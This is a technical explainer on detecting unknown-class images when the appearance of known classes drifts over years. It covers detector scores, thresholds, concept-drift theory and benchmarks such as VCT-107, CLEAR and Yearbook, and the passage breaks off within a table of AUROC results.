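# Detecting unknown objects in images when the look of known classes changes over time

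## What is the problem, and how does gradual drift differ from a one-off shift?

Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of machine learning that deals with inputs for which a model has no right answer. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the picture shows something that is not on the list. A detector running beside the classifier is meant to flag those pictures. Researchers usually calibrate the detector on images from a single period and don't update it afterwards, but the appearance of known classes such as cameras, buses and clothes changes over time. After some years, the detector may start to flag pictures of these classes as unknown, or separate them less well from objects that really are unknown.

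Suppose a classifier was trained in 2008 on photographs of ten everyday objects, including cameras. Years later, it is given a photograph of a slim mirrorless camera unlike any in the training set and another of an okapi. The detector should accept the camera, because it belongs to a known class, and flag the okapi, because it doesn't. This is difficult because detectors roughly measure how much an image differs from the training photographs, and both of these do.

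### Scores, thresholds and two ways to be wrong

An image is *in-distribution* (ID) when it belongs to one of the classes the classifier learned to recognise, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it belongs to none of them. By this definition the mirrorless camera is ID, even if it looks odd. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), which studies how classifiers age, instead uses "OOD accuracy" for accuracy on later images of the same classes. The images it calls OOD are the ones a detector should let through.

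The detector gives each image a numerical *score*, accepts the image as ID if the score is at or above a *threshold*, and flags it as OOD otherwise. Flagging the mirrorless camera is a *false rejection*. Accepting the okapi, which the classifier will then assign to one of its ten known classes, is a *missed OOD*. (Researchers call this second error a false positive because they treat ID as the positive class.) *Coverage* is the share of ID images that the detector accepts at the current threshold, so at 95% coverage it wrongly rejects one in twenty. Raising the threshold reduces missed OODs but increases false rejections.

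Nearly every paper reports two summary figures, *FPR95* and *AUROC*. FPR95 is the share of OOD test images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of the ID test images pass. If 950 of 1,000 ID images and 300 of 1,000 OOD images pass, FPR95 is 30%, and lower is better. The evaluator sets this threshold using the test images themselves, which is not possible for a detector in use. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It involves no threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold its operator chose.

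These figures depend heavily on how similar the unknown objects are to the known ones. Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, compared several detectors on easy and hard cases. With a network pre-trained on a large general image collection, telling dogs from food, plants, birds or cars was nearly solved. When they split one food collection into 46 known and 47 unknown dishes, the best method reached an AUROC of only 0.857. Drift makes the problem worse because a new camera may look less like the old cameras than some unknown gadget does.

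Much recent work builds its detectors on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder output vectors in a shared space, so the angle between two vectors measures how well a picture fits a phrase. To classify a picture, one encodes a phrase for each class ("a photo of a camera") and picks the phrase closest to the picture. Maximum Concept Matching turns this classifier into a detector. It divides the similarities by a constant called the temperature, converts them with the softmax function into probabilities that sum to one, and takes the largest as the score. This works if an okapi fits none of the ten phrases much better than the others, because its score is then low.

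### The problem stated formally

Naiknaware and Sekeh (2026), in *T-QPM*, a paper on a CLIP-based detector for images that change over the years, give a compact statement of the task. Time runs in *periods* t = 0, 1, …, T, each a dated slice of the data such as a year (the papers say "timestep"). The label set Y = {y₁, …, y_K} stays fixed throughout. In period t the images come from a distribution D_t, and D_t moves gradually from one period to the next because the known classes change their look. The detector needs a scoring function S and a threshold δ such that, for every t,

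S(x, t) ≥ δ when x comes from D_t and shows a class in Y,

S(x, t) < δ when x shows a class outside Y.

No real detector satisfies both conditions for every image, so the practical aim is to keep coverage high and miss few OOD images in every period.

Their version fixes δ in period 0 and never changes it. It also gives the detector labelled ID images from each new period, but no OOD examples. This is a generous assumption, because someone has to collect and label pictures of the latest cameras every year. A detector with labels only from period 0 has to meet the same two conditions with far less information.

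Images in the open world differ from the training images for two quite separate reasons, and Naiknaware and Sekeh write the incoming stream as a mixture:

P_wild = (1 − π_cov − π_sem) · P_in + π_cov · P_cov + π_sem · P_sem

Here P_in is the original distribution, and the two π are the shares of altered and unknown images. P_cov holds images under *covariate shift*, where the look changes but the set of classes stays the same, such as a car in fog when the system was trained on sunny scenes, or a dog in a noisy image. P_sem holds images under *semantic shift*, which show classes the system never learned, such as a bear on the road. Naiknaware and Sekeh call both "types of OOD". In this report, OOD refers only to semantic shift, because the detector has to flag the bear as unknown but still recognize the foggy car as a car.

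*Temporal drift* is covariate shift that builds up over successive periods. The mirrorless camera, like the car in fog, is therefore a known object whose appearance has changed, but the camera's change came about gradually.

### One jump or many small steps

A faulty software update could turn every picture from a street camera greyish overnight. The camera's lens could also gradually yellow and cloud, leaving the pictures just as poor after ten years. The final pictures would be equally far from the training images in both cases, so a benchmark that compared only the first year with the last would not show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

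*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines measures that distinguish gradual drift from a one-off shift. The *magnitude* of a drift is D(t, u), a distance between the distributions at times t and u, and its *duration* is u − t. Its *path length* is the total distance covered along the way, and its *rate* is the speed at a given moment. If the overnight fault and the lens both produce a drift of magnitude 1, the fault covers it in one step and the lens in ten steps of about 0.1. The paper calls a drift gradual when the distribution never moves more than a set amount within a set window of time. Someone has to choose that amount and window, and the choice can change the answer, since the same ten years look smooth in yearly slices but rather abrupt in two slices of five.

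The order of the images carries information only when the change is gradual. The software fault divides the images into those taken before it and those taken after, and the later ones could be shuffled without losing anything. The lens's fifth year lies between its fourth and sixth, so shuffling the years increases the path length by making the sequence double back on itself. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, the path length is never less than the magnitude, and the two are equal only when the drift goes straight to its end point, which fashion does not always do.

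Small steps also make recent images a useful guide to current ones. If D_t moves by at most 0.1 a year, last year's images are within 0.1 of this year's, whichever direction the change took, and images from three years ago are within 0.3. No such bound applies on the night of the software fault, when the previous day's images were a bad guide to the new ones. Once the greyness has settled, however, one recalibration corrects for it permanently, whereas under drift every recalibration starts to become outdated immediately.

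Researchers have measured how quickly old training data becomes less useful for classifiers, if not for detectors. Iovine and colleagues divide an older model's accuracy on images from a later year by the accuracy of a model trained on that later year. On satellite images, a network updated yearly kept this ratio at or above a lenient threshold of 60% for an average of 5.1 years after the updates stopped. The true average may be higher because the observations ended at six years.

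A monitor could detect the overnight fault by comparing today's images with yesterday's, and raise an alarm when it happens. The same comparison would never reveal the clouding lens, because each day's change is smaller than the ordinary variation between batches of images. Comparing today's images with those from year 0 will eventually show the change, but it gives no natural point at which to say that the drift has happened.

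A benchmark from another field puts numbers on this. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, injected nine kinds of fault into a simulated lunar lander under the control of a trained program and ran eight detectors on the resulting flight records. Each fault began at step 166 of at most 500, which left up to 334 steps in which to notice it. Three of the faults bear on the contrast between jump and drift:

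| Fault | How it arrives | Best AUROC | Mean delay of that detector's alarm | Earliest mean alarm of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime switch | at once, in the recorded readings | 0.997 | 0 steps | 0 steps |
| Dynamics scaling | at once, in the lander's motion | 0.927 | 297 steps | 27 steps |
| Gradual drift | over 200 steps, in the lander's motion | 0.869 | 326 steps | 81 steps |

Gradual drift is more fairly compared with dynamics scaling than with a regime switch. Dynamics scaling multiplies the lander's movements by a constant from the first step of the fault, and gradual drift raises the same kind of multiplier bit by bit. A regime switch shifts and widens the recorded readings after the flight, while gradual drift alters the physics during it, so the two differ in kind as well as in speed. Comparing the top row (0.997 and an instant alarm) with the bottom row (0.869 and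 an alarm that hardly ever comes) therefore exaggerates the effect of a gradual change. Compared with dynamics scaling, gradual drift lowered AUROC by about 0.06 and delayed the earliest alarm from 27 steps to 81.

Part of even this difference is arithmetic. Mittag and colleagues also varied the strength of the abrupt fault and found that the AUROC of the best detector fell from 0.927 at a severity of 0.8 to 0.608 at 0.1, and a ramp spends its opening steps in the weak range. Nor does the delay of 326 steps say much about drift. The detector in question sounds its alarm only above the highest score it gave to clean validation flights, and it was nearly as slow (297 steps) when the fault came at once. What survives is modest and believable, for one simulated environment with twenty flights per fault: slow onset makes a change harder to rank and later to notice. The false alarms point the same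 way. At a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous readings, that detector also flagged 17% of the clean ones under the abrupt fault and 49% under the gradual one. (This is the benchmark's own FPR95, which counts anomalies as the positive class and so runs the other way round from the one defined above.)

In the lander, drift is the fault that the detector exists to flag, but this does not carry over to photographs. If the look of cameras, a known class, has drifted, an image detector should still accept each picture of a camera, although its operator would want to know that cameras in general have changed. Accepting a picture is a decision about one image, while recognising the change is a judgement about the whole stream. Techapanurak and Okatani separate the two problems for that reason. An irrelevant or novel object requires a decision on a single image. For an outdoor camera whose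 pictures deteriorate with age, they argue that one can and should pool many images, especially when the decline is slow, to estimate whether the classifier still gets them right.

### What research on data streams had already worked out

Years before anyone ran CLIP on dated photographs, researchers working on *data streams* were studying how models handle data that changes over time. Their data, such as network connections, card payments and sensor readings, arrived continuously, and they called the problem *concept drift*. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, by Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, which later papers cite as the standard survey, uses the term primarily for a change over time in the relation between input and target. Webb and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs and labels, so drift has occurred between times t and u whenever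 P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y).

The broad definition covers two kinds of drift that need different fixes. In *real* drift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input now deserves a different label. Webb and colleagues give the example of a tax reform, after which a taxpayer with unchanged attributes may no longer be compliant. In *virtual* drift, only P(X) changes, and the correct label for each input stays the same. Techapanurak and Okatani point out that the ageing outdoor camera is a case of virtual drift. The arrival of mirrorless cameras is another.

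Stream researchers have tended to regard virtual drift as the lesser problem. According to *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023), it does not impair learning models, and one needs to detect it mainly to avoid false alarms and needless retraining. The method in *A Neighbor-Searching Discrepancy-based Drift Detection Scheme for Learning Evolving Data* (2024) ignores it on purpose. For a classifier with a sound boundary between cameras and buses this is reasonable enough. An OOD detector is in a different position, and a line of algebra shows why. Write p_t(x) for the density of known-class images in period t, q(x) for the density of unknown ones, and π for the share of unknown images. By Bayes' rule,

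P_t(known | x) = (1 − π) p_t(x) / [(1 − π) p_t(x) + π q(x)]

If p_t changes while q and π stay fixed, the left-hand side changes wherever known and unknown images overlap. For example, a thin glass slab was good evidence of "not a camera" in one decade but rather poor evidence in another. Drift that is virtual for choosing among known classes is therefore real for deciding whether an object is known or unknown, so the reassuring conclusion about virtual drift in the stream literature does not apply to detectors.

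The same literature also classifies drift by how it unfolds over time. *Concept Drift Detection from Multi-Class Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021) defines *sudden* drift as a switch at one instant, *incremental* drift as a continuous passage from old to new, and *gradual* drift as a period in which inputs alternate between the old and new distributions, with the old appearing less and less. In *recurring* drift, a past concept returns. What image papers call gradual is mostly incremental in this scheme, though photographs contain some of both, because designs change a little each year and people keep using old cameras alongside new ones. Webb and colleagues criticized earlier definitions for not settling which patterns of change count as gradual. They also noted that much of the literature implicitly assumes drift comes in episodes with stable periods before and after, which may not hold for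 the look of clothes.

### Telling a changed class from a new one

Researchers in this field call the appearance of classes that no model in use has learned *concept evolution*. *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints* (Masud, Gao and colleagues, 2009) addresses it together with drift. The paper's system, ECSMiner, summarises the training data as a set of spheres around cluster centres and keeps an ensemble of six classifiers, which it updates as labelled data arrive. An input that falls outside the spheres of all six classifiers might belong to a new class, but it might equally be noise or come from a known class that has drifted, so the system holds it in a buffer until more such inputs arrive.

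For each suspect x it then compares two averages: d_out, the mean distance to the q nearest fellow suspects, and d_known, the mean distance to the q nearest members of the closest known class. The statistic is

(d_known − d_out) / max(d_known, d_out)

which lies between −1 and +1 and is positive when x sits closer to the other suspects than to anything known. Once more than q suspects (50 in the experiments) have positive values for every classifier in the ensemble, the system declares a new class. In the main runs it had to classify each input before another 400 had arrived, and it received the true label after 1,000.

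On a synthetic stream with drift and no new classes, ECSMiner falsely rejected 0.0% of the inputs, against 2.4% and 1.1% for two baselines. Masud and colleagues take this as proof that drift does not cause false detections of new classes. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the inputs in that stream are random points in a fixed cube and only the plane dividing the two labels moves. This is real drift, in which the labels change but the input distribution P(X) does not, so there is little reason to expect false alarms from a detector that relies on where inputs lie. A second synthetic stream is closer to the camera case, because the class averages move at a constant rate while new classes appear. With decision trees as the classifiers, ECSMiner missed 0.0% of the new-class inputs and falsely rejected 0.02% of the known ones. On real records of forest types, it missed 0.2% and falsely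 rejected 3.0%. The baselines falsely rejected fewer inputs (1.1% and 0.2%) but missed 31% and 70% of the new-class inputs.

Two features of the set-up help to explain these good numbers. The method waits before it decides, which a detector that must judge each photograph as it arrives cannot do, and it receives true labels. The labels matter because cohesion among suspects separates a new class from scattered noise but not, by itself, from a known class with a new look. Fifty mirrorless cameras would also sit close together and at some distance from the older cameras. Labels keep the spheres up to date and prevent this confusion when the drift is slow, but if labels stop or a design changes quickly, the cameras form the same kind of cluster as the okapis.

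Classes that disappear and later return complicate the problem further. ECSMiner drops classifiers for outdated classes and will report such a class as new if it reappears. *Detecting recurring and novel classes in concept-drifting data streams* (Masud, Al-Khateeb and colleagues, 2011) treats this as a mistake common to the techniques of the time.

Later work has not closed the gap. *DeepStreamCE* (Chambers and Gaber, 2020) applied the detection of new classes, or concept evolution, to image networks by monitoring neuron activations in a stream of small photographs. It outperformed OpenMax, an established method for rejecting unknown classes. But its known and new classes all came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection whose pictures carry no dates, so only the set of classes changed. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) works on numerical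 data and uses two copies of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and does so badly on unfamiliar input. One copy retrains after every drift alarm. The other, which identifies unknown classes, changes only when somebody confirms that a new class has arrived. The evaluation covers 1,950 synthetic streams, but the known classes do not drift in those that test the recognition of unknown inputs, so the experiment does not show how well the second copy handles drift in known classes.

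### What is it that drifts?

Komorniczak also counts the arrival of a new class as a special case of concept drift, which is reasonable because it changes P(X). "Drift" can therefore mean the arrival of a new class as well as a change in how known classes look. The literature on OOD detection has a similar ambiguity. In T-QPM and the earlier Temp-SCONE, "temporal" refers to known classes whose look changes from period to period. In other work, such as OODD and TINS, two methods that adapt to the images they receive during use, the known classes stay fixed and the unknown images change, for example from textures one week to street signs the next.

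The two problems need nearly opposite fixes. When the known classes change in appearance, the detector's model of them is out of date and must be updated, at the risk of learning unknown objects as known. When the unknown objects change instead, the model of the known classes is still correct, and the detector improves by learning what the current unknown objects look like. Success at the second task is no evidence of success at the first, because it doesn't test whether the detector can still accept known classes after, for example, a change of camera. Titles and abstracts often don't make clear which problem a paper studies, but the experiments show whether the images of the known or the unknown classes change from one period to the next.

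## How much does the look of ordinary things change over the years?

Researchers measure drift in known classes by keeping the list of classes fixed, training a classifier on photographs from one period and testing it on those from other periods. On web photographs of everyday things, accuracy falls by several percentage points over six to twelve years. It falls more for manufactured objects than for animals and plants, and less when the classifier builds on a network pretrained on a large image collection.

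Falling classifier accuracy is good evidence that the look of known classes drifts, but we can't calculate from it how many known objects a detector will wrongly reject as unknown. A classifier makes a new mistake when a changed camera looks more like a bus or a computer than like a camera. A camera can change a lot without going that far and still score below a detector's threshold.

### 107 classes on Flickr, 2007 to 2020

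The broadest measurement uses VCT-107 ("Visual Classes through Time"), a dataset that Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*. It contains 951,176 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, in five two-year periods from 2007–08 to 2019–20, with a one-year gap between periods. The 107 classes include animals, plants, food, vehicles, buildings, clothes and household objects. ChatGPT supplied the candidate class names, and Flickr's search engine supplied up to 3,000 pictures per class and year. A clustering program grouped similar pictures, and annotators judged which ones showed the class. The test set includes only pictures on which three annotators agreed.

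Pégeot and colleagues turned each picture into a vector with DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on 142 million images without labels. They trained only a final linear layer on top of it, using 200 pictures per class from a single period. Accuracy on pictures from other periods was 3.8% lower on average and 7.2% lower at most. The drop generally grew with the gap in time, whether the test pictures were older or newer. Methods that updated the classifier period by period recovered accuracy on past periods but did not improve it on future ones.

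With only 20 training pictures per class, the average drop in accuracy outside the training period shrank to 2.0%. This happened because using so few pictures lowered accuracy by 5.2% in the training period but by only 3.3% in other periods. Pégeot and colleagues take the smaller drop as a sign that strong pre-training copes well with drift, but a classifier that is weak in every period will show a small drop however much the classes change.

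Human-made classes lost more accuracy than natural ones. Cars, laptops and skyscrapers looked different in the last period, while lions looked much the same. Animals and plants were also the easiest topics to classify at the start, which could hide some of their drift, since a class far from its neighbours can move a little without causing errors. The Fréchet distance avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the classifier. It compares the centre and spread of two sets of vectors, here the DINOv2 vectors of one class in two periods. The distance was highest for the two topics that lost the most accuracy, but it grew with the gap in time for every topic, including animals and plants. Since many detectors measure distance from stored training data, this second result is more relevant to them than the accuracy figures.

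### Ten fast-changing concepts, 2007 to 2014

Naiknaware and Sekeh test their detector on CLEAR, an image collection with 10-class and 100-class versions. Lin, Shi and colleagues built the original from a public archive of Flickr uploads (*The CLEAR Benchmark*, 2022). They sorted about 7.85 million photographs by upload date and divided them into eleven "buckets" of 713,626 each. Papers usually date CLEAR to 2004–2014, but the first bucket, which runs to April 2007, has no labels. The ten labelled buckets run from April 2007 to April 2014, each covering seven to eleven months. They are not calendar years, although *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes the ten tasks it takes from the 100-class version as "one per year".

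The original classes are computer, camera, bus, sweater, dress, racing, hockey, cosplay, baseball and soccer, plus a background class for pictures of none of them. Lin and colleagues used CLIP to rank the photographs in each bucket by how well they matched a phrase for the class, and took the top 600. Crowd workers then removed mistakes, leaving 300 pictures per class.

A linear classifier trained on the first labelled bucket reached 90% accuracy on new pictures from that bucket and 82% on pictures from the tenth. Accuracy declined steadily in between, which is the best evidence from these collections that the change is gradual.

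Two choices affected the eight-point loss in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues picked concepts because they change quickly, so an average class would probably lose less. But the CLIP ranking keeps only the 600 pictures in each bucket that best fit the phrase, and a camera with an unfamiliar design is less likely to be among them, so the drift probably looks smaller than it was. The ranking also means that testing a CLIP-based detector on CLEAR uses ID photographs that CLIP itself selected as good matches.

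### School portraits, 1930 to 2013

An earlier and much larger loss comes from *Wild-Time*, a benchmark that Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled from five dated datasets. One of them, Yearbook, consists of portraits from American high schools, and the classifier has to tell whether the student is male or female. The portraits come from 128 schools in 27 states, and Yao and colleagues reduced them to grey images of 32 by 32 pixels. (They give the number of portraits as 33,431 in one place and 37,189 in another; their yearly counts add up to the second.)

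After training on portraits up to 1970, the classifier was right on 98.0% of unseen portraits from the same years but only 79.5% of later ones. In the worst year it was right on 63.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers.

Yao and colleagues tried a range of dividing years and kept the one with the largest gap, so the loss of 18 points shouldn't be taken as typical. Accuracy also did not fall steadily. It was higher on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, which suggests that fashion had partly returned to styles in the classifier's training data. *Wild-Time* also includes satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, where accuracy fell by only four points, from 58.1% to 54.1%.

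Iovine and colleagues later reran Yearbook with a model for every year. With ordinary training, accuracy averaged 94.7% in the training year and 91.8% in the years that followed, a usual loss of about three points. They also asked how much of the sharp drop around 1970 came from an outdated model and how much from portraits that had become harder to classify. One model fell from about 99% to 77% at that point. This was about 90% of the accuracy of models trained on the later years, so those models must have reached only about 86% (77 divided by 0.9). By this estimate, about 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder portraits and about 9 from the model's age.

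The two parts affect a detector differently. If men and women begin to wear their hair alike, a classifier will confuse them more often, but the pictures will look no less like school portraits. The other part, where new portraits no longer resemble the reference portraits, is a bigger problem for a detector.

### Why CORe50 doesn't show change over the years

Naiknaware and Sekeh list a third collection, CORe50, among their temporal benchmarks. In *CORe50*, Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017) filmed 50 household objects in ten categories, such as cups, scissors and mobile phones. They filmed each object in eleven sessions, eight indoors and three outdoors, with different backgrounds and lighting. According to *CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition* (2020), a session holds about 300 frames of each object, or roughly fifteen seconds of video at 20 frames a second.

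The same 50 objects appear in every session. The phone in the last session is the same one as in the first, held in front of a different background, so later sessions contain no new phone designs. The order of the sessions doesn't matter either, and swapping the third and eighth would leave the task unchanged.

CORe50 is useful for testing whether a detector still accepts a known object after a sudden change of scene. Naiknaware and Sekeh describe its shifts as more abrupt than CLEAR's. They train the detector "across 10 recording sessions in order of acquisition", but the sudden changes between sessions are unrelated to one another. Lin and colleagues had already criticised collections of this type because the people filming choose each change of lighting and background.

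### What causes the change?

Photographs of a class can change for four reasons. Manufacturers redesign the object, or fashions change. Cameras and image-processing software change, so the same object produces a different picture. People photograph different examples, or the same ones in different settings. The method of collecting pictures may also favour different kinds of picture in different years. Only the first is a change in the objects themselves, but the images a detector receives combine all four.

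VCT-107 comes closest to separating changes in design from the other causes, because its animals serve as a rough control. People photographed lions and laptops with the same changing cameras and uploaded both to the same site. Lions did not change, so the growing distance between old and new animal pictures must come from the other causes. The extra loss for human-made classes then points to design, though not conclusively, since people may also have changed their minds about which cars or laptops are worth photographing. Vintage cars appear in both the first and last periods. Pégeot and colleagues add that Flickr's users differed over time in location and social background, which affects classes such as buildings most.

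CLEAR has no such control, because Lin and colleagues chose all ten concepts for their tendency to change. Its buckets are also short enough to differ by season. The ninth runs from February to September 2013 and includes a northern summer, while the tenth runs from September 2013 to April 2014 and doesn't. This may affect pictures of dresses or baseball even without any drift. Lin and colleagues used only upload dates to sort the photographs, so an old photograph uploaded late counts as new. The archive also records capture dates and camera models, so a researcher could compare pictures taken with the same camera in different years.

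They also point out that the word "camera" came to include smartphones during the decade. That part of the change is real drift, because the same picture of a phone might be correctly labeled "camera" in 2013 but not in 2005.

Every picture in Yearbook is a frontal portrait, so the subject and pose barely vary, and people's choice of what to photograph matters little. Hair, glasses, clothes and the habit of smiling still change along with lighting, photographic style and the mix of students, and nothing in the dataset separates these causes. CORe50 isolates the effect of setting by keeping the objects and the recording device the same, so it can't measure any of the slower causes. Isolating the effect of design would require photographs of old and new models of the same object, taken with one camera in one setting, and none of the four collections has these.

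### Does larger pretraining reduce the loss?

Pretraining clearly helps, and CLEAR provides the cleanest evidence. A small network trained from scratch scored 75.5% on the current bucket and 72.7% on the next, a loss of 2.8 points. Under the same training scheme, a linear layer on top of a larger pre-trained network went from 91.6% to 90.5%, a loss of 1.1 points. The larger network was pre-trained only on unlabelled photographs from the first bucket, all uploaded before April 2007, so its advantage cannot have come from seeing later designs, an explanation that can't be ruled out for most large models.

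Whether still more pretraining helps further is less certain. Pégeot and colleagues compared four networks of similar size on VCT-107, each with a linear layer trained on 200 pictures per class and period:

| Network | Earlier training data | Largest accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k, a standard labelled collection | 9.0% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million unlabelled images | 7.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet | 6.7% |
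| CLIP | over 400 million captioned images | 5.5% |

The loss in accuracy generally shrinks as the number of training images grows, but DINOv2 learned from far more images than the ImageNet-21k network and lost half a point more. That difference means little, because each period has 8,560 test images, and at 90% accuracy sampling error alone can shift the difference between two periods by about half a point. The step from 9.0% to 5.5% is too large for sampling error to explain. Although CLIP's loss was small, DINOv2 was more accurate overall.

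The type of pretraining seems to matter less than the breadth of the data. In *Wild-Time*, two methods that learn from images without labels did no better than ordinary training on the later portraits, scoring 78.6% and 78.4% against 79.5%. Pégeot and colleagues likewise attribute the ImageNet-1k network's weakness to the quantity of its data.

All four networks in the table still lost accuracy, and there is evidence that newer vision-language models can also detect when a picture was taken. *A Matter of Time* (2025) tested how well such models can date photographs from six classes of object. Versions of Open-CLIP and EVA-CLIP, two families of CLIP-style models, did best, and results depended strongly on the training data. The models may be using the design of the object or merely the colours and grain of an old print. In both cases, their vectors differ systematically between periods, which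 can mislead a detector even if the classifier's answers stay the same.

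## Why does a detector calibrated on one period get worse?

A detector scores each image against a reference, such as the classifier's weights, a store of training features or a list of class phrases. Its builders fix both the reference and the threshold at calibration. As the look of a known class such as cameras changes, new photographs of that class match the old reference less well, so their scores fall and more of them drop below the threshold. How far the scores fall depends on how the detector computes them.

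### Following a camera through three kinds of score

The ten-class classifier from 2008 turns a photograph x into a feature vector z, a list of numbers that summarises the picture. It then turns z into ten outputs called *logits*, f₁(x), …, f₁₀(x), one per class. A higher logit means a better fit to that class.

The simplest detectors need only the logits. *Maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the classifier's confidence in its top class:

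S_MSP(x) = max_k exp f_k(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x)

The *energy score* adds up the evidence for all classes instead of comparing them:

S_energy(x) = log Σ_j exp f_j(x)

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of an old camera a logit of 8 for "camera" and 2 for each of the other nine classes. The MSP is 0.98 and the energy score is 8.0. For a slim mirrorless camera, the "camera" logit is 5 and the others are still 2, so the MSP falls to 0.69 and the energy score to 5.4, although the classifier still gives the right answer. If all ten logits had fallen by 3 instead, the energy score would have dropped to 5.0, but the MSP would have stayed at 0.98 because it depends only on the differences between logits. The same drift can therefore make one detector reject a picture as unknown without affecting another.

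Other detectors measure distance to stored features. The usual version, the Mahalanobis distance, keeps an average vector μ_c for each class and a matrix Σ that records how much the training features vary in each direction:

S_dist(x) = − min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

If drift moves the features of all cameras by a vector d, their average squared distance from the old camera centre grows by dᵀΣ⁻¹d. The inverse of Σ gives most weight to directions in which the training features hardly varied. If every camera in the training set had a protruding lens, a camera without one could score much lower for that reason alone. The added distance is quadratic in d, so steady drift has little effect at first, but after ten equal yearly steps in one direction the added distance is a hundred times what it was after the first. Nearest-neighbour detectors use the distance to the k-th closest training image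 instead of a class centre, and they also depend on which images were stored at calibration.

For a CLIP-based detector the reference is text. With t_k for the vector of the k-th class phrase and τ for the temperature, Maximum Concept Matching computes

S_CLIP(x) = max_k exp(cos(z, t_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(z, t_j)/τ)

The vector for "a photo of a camera" is fixed and reflects the captioned photographs that CLIP learned from, even though the phrase mentions no particular year. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to that phrase and 0.20 to each of the nine others. At a temperature of 0.05, it scores 0.45. A new camera design with a similarity of 0.27 to the "camera" phrase and the same similarity to the others scores 0.31. As with MSP, an equal fall in all ten similarities would leave the score unchanged.

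None of these formulas directly measures whether an object belongs to a known class. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that distance scores measure how unusual the features are, while logit scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to give. In their test, logit scores separated ImageNet-1k photographs that show objects from several known classes from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A camera photographed beside a laptop could therefore get a low logit score even if its design had not changed.

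### A stale threshold and lost separation

Drift can make a detector worse in two ways. The threshold can go *stale*, meaning it no longer gives the coverage its operator intended. The detector can also lose *separation*, meaning ID and OOD scores overlap more than before, so no threshold gives the old combination of error rates.

An example with invented scores shows the difference. Before the drift, ID scores have mean 3 and OOD scores have mean 0, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The operator sets the threshold at 1.355 to accept 95% of ID images. The drift then lowers either the ID scores alone or all scores by 0.5.

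| | Before drift | Only ID scores fall | ID and OOD scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means (ID, OOD) | 3, 0 | 2.5, 0 | 2.5, −0.5 |
| False rejection at 1.355 | 5% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Missed OOD at 1.355 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| FPR95 | 8.8% | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.961 | 0.983 |

If all scores fall together, only the threshold needs updating, and lowering it by 0.5, to 0.855, restores both original error rates. If only the ID scores fall, the same correction brings coverage back to 95%, but the share of OOD objects missed rises from 8.8% to 19.6%. Recalibration can then reduce one error only by increasing the other. Before the correction, the false rejection rate is 12.6% in both cases, so an operator who looks only at that rate can't tell which has happened.

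The reason is visible in a formula that Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use for normally distributed scores. At coverage λ, the share of missed OOD images is

Φ( (μ_OOD − μ_ID)/σ_OOD + (σ_ID/σ_OOD) · Φ⁻¹(λ) )

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the scores and Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution below a. The means enter only through their difference, so an equal fall in both cancels out.

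The formula also shows that drift can cause harm without lowering the average ID score. For example, people keep using old cameras alongside new ones, which may spread the scores out without changing their mean. If the ID mean stays at 3 and the standard deviation grows to 1.5, false rejection at the old threshold is 13.6%, about the same as in the table, but FPR95 rises to 29.7%.

An average over classes can hide a high false rejection rate in one class. Suppose only cameras drift, they make up a tenth of the ID images, and their scores fall by 1.5. The detector then rejects 44% of cameras, but its overall false rejection rate is only 8.9%. Such uneven drift is realistic, since human-made classes lost more classifier accuracy than natural ones on VCT-107.

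A redesign of cameras changes only pictures that contain cameras, so it should reduce the separation between the scores of known and unknown objects. New image processing in phones changes pictures of both, and might shift both sets of scores together, leaving the operator's threshold out of date. AUROC and FPR95 reflect only the loss of separation, because neither uses that threshold. Correcting the threshold requires some knowledge of current ID scores, which an operator without recent labels has to estimate.

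### Changed appearance can count for more than a new class

Until a few years ago, benchmarks made it hard to tell what detectors were responding to. They usually took unknown classes from a different collection than the known ones, so the unknown images also differed in style, and a detector could do well by picking up the style. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built a test set to remove this advantage. The known classes were the thousand in ImageNet-1k, and the unknown ones came from the larger ImageNet-21k, whose images were collected in the same way. They removed any unknown class that contained a known class or fell under one, along with all living things and classes that people confuse, such as violas and violins. After about 26 hours of manual selection and checking, 31,807 images from 637 classes remained.

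Yang and colleagues then compared these new classes with ordinary ImageNet-1k photographs and with three sets of altered images of known classes: photographs with corruptions such as blur and noise, renditions such as cartoons, and sketches. They tested nine scores on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the scores, with the altered images counted as ID.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted | Renditions | Sketches |
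|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
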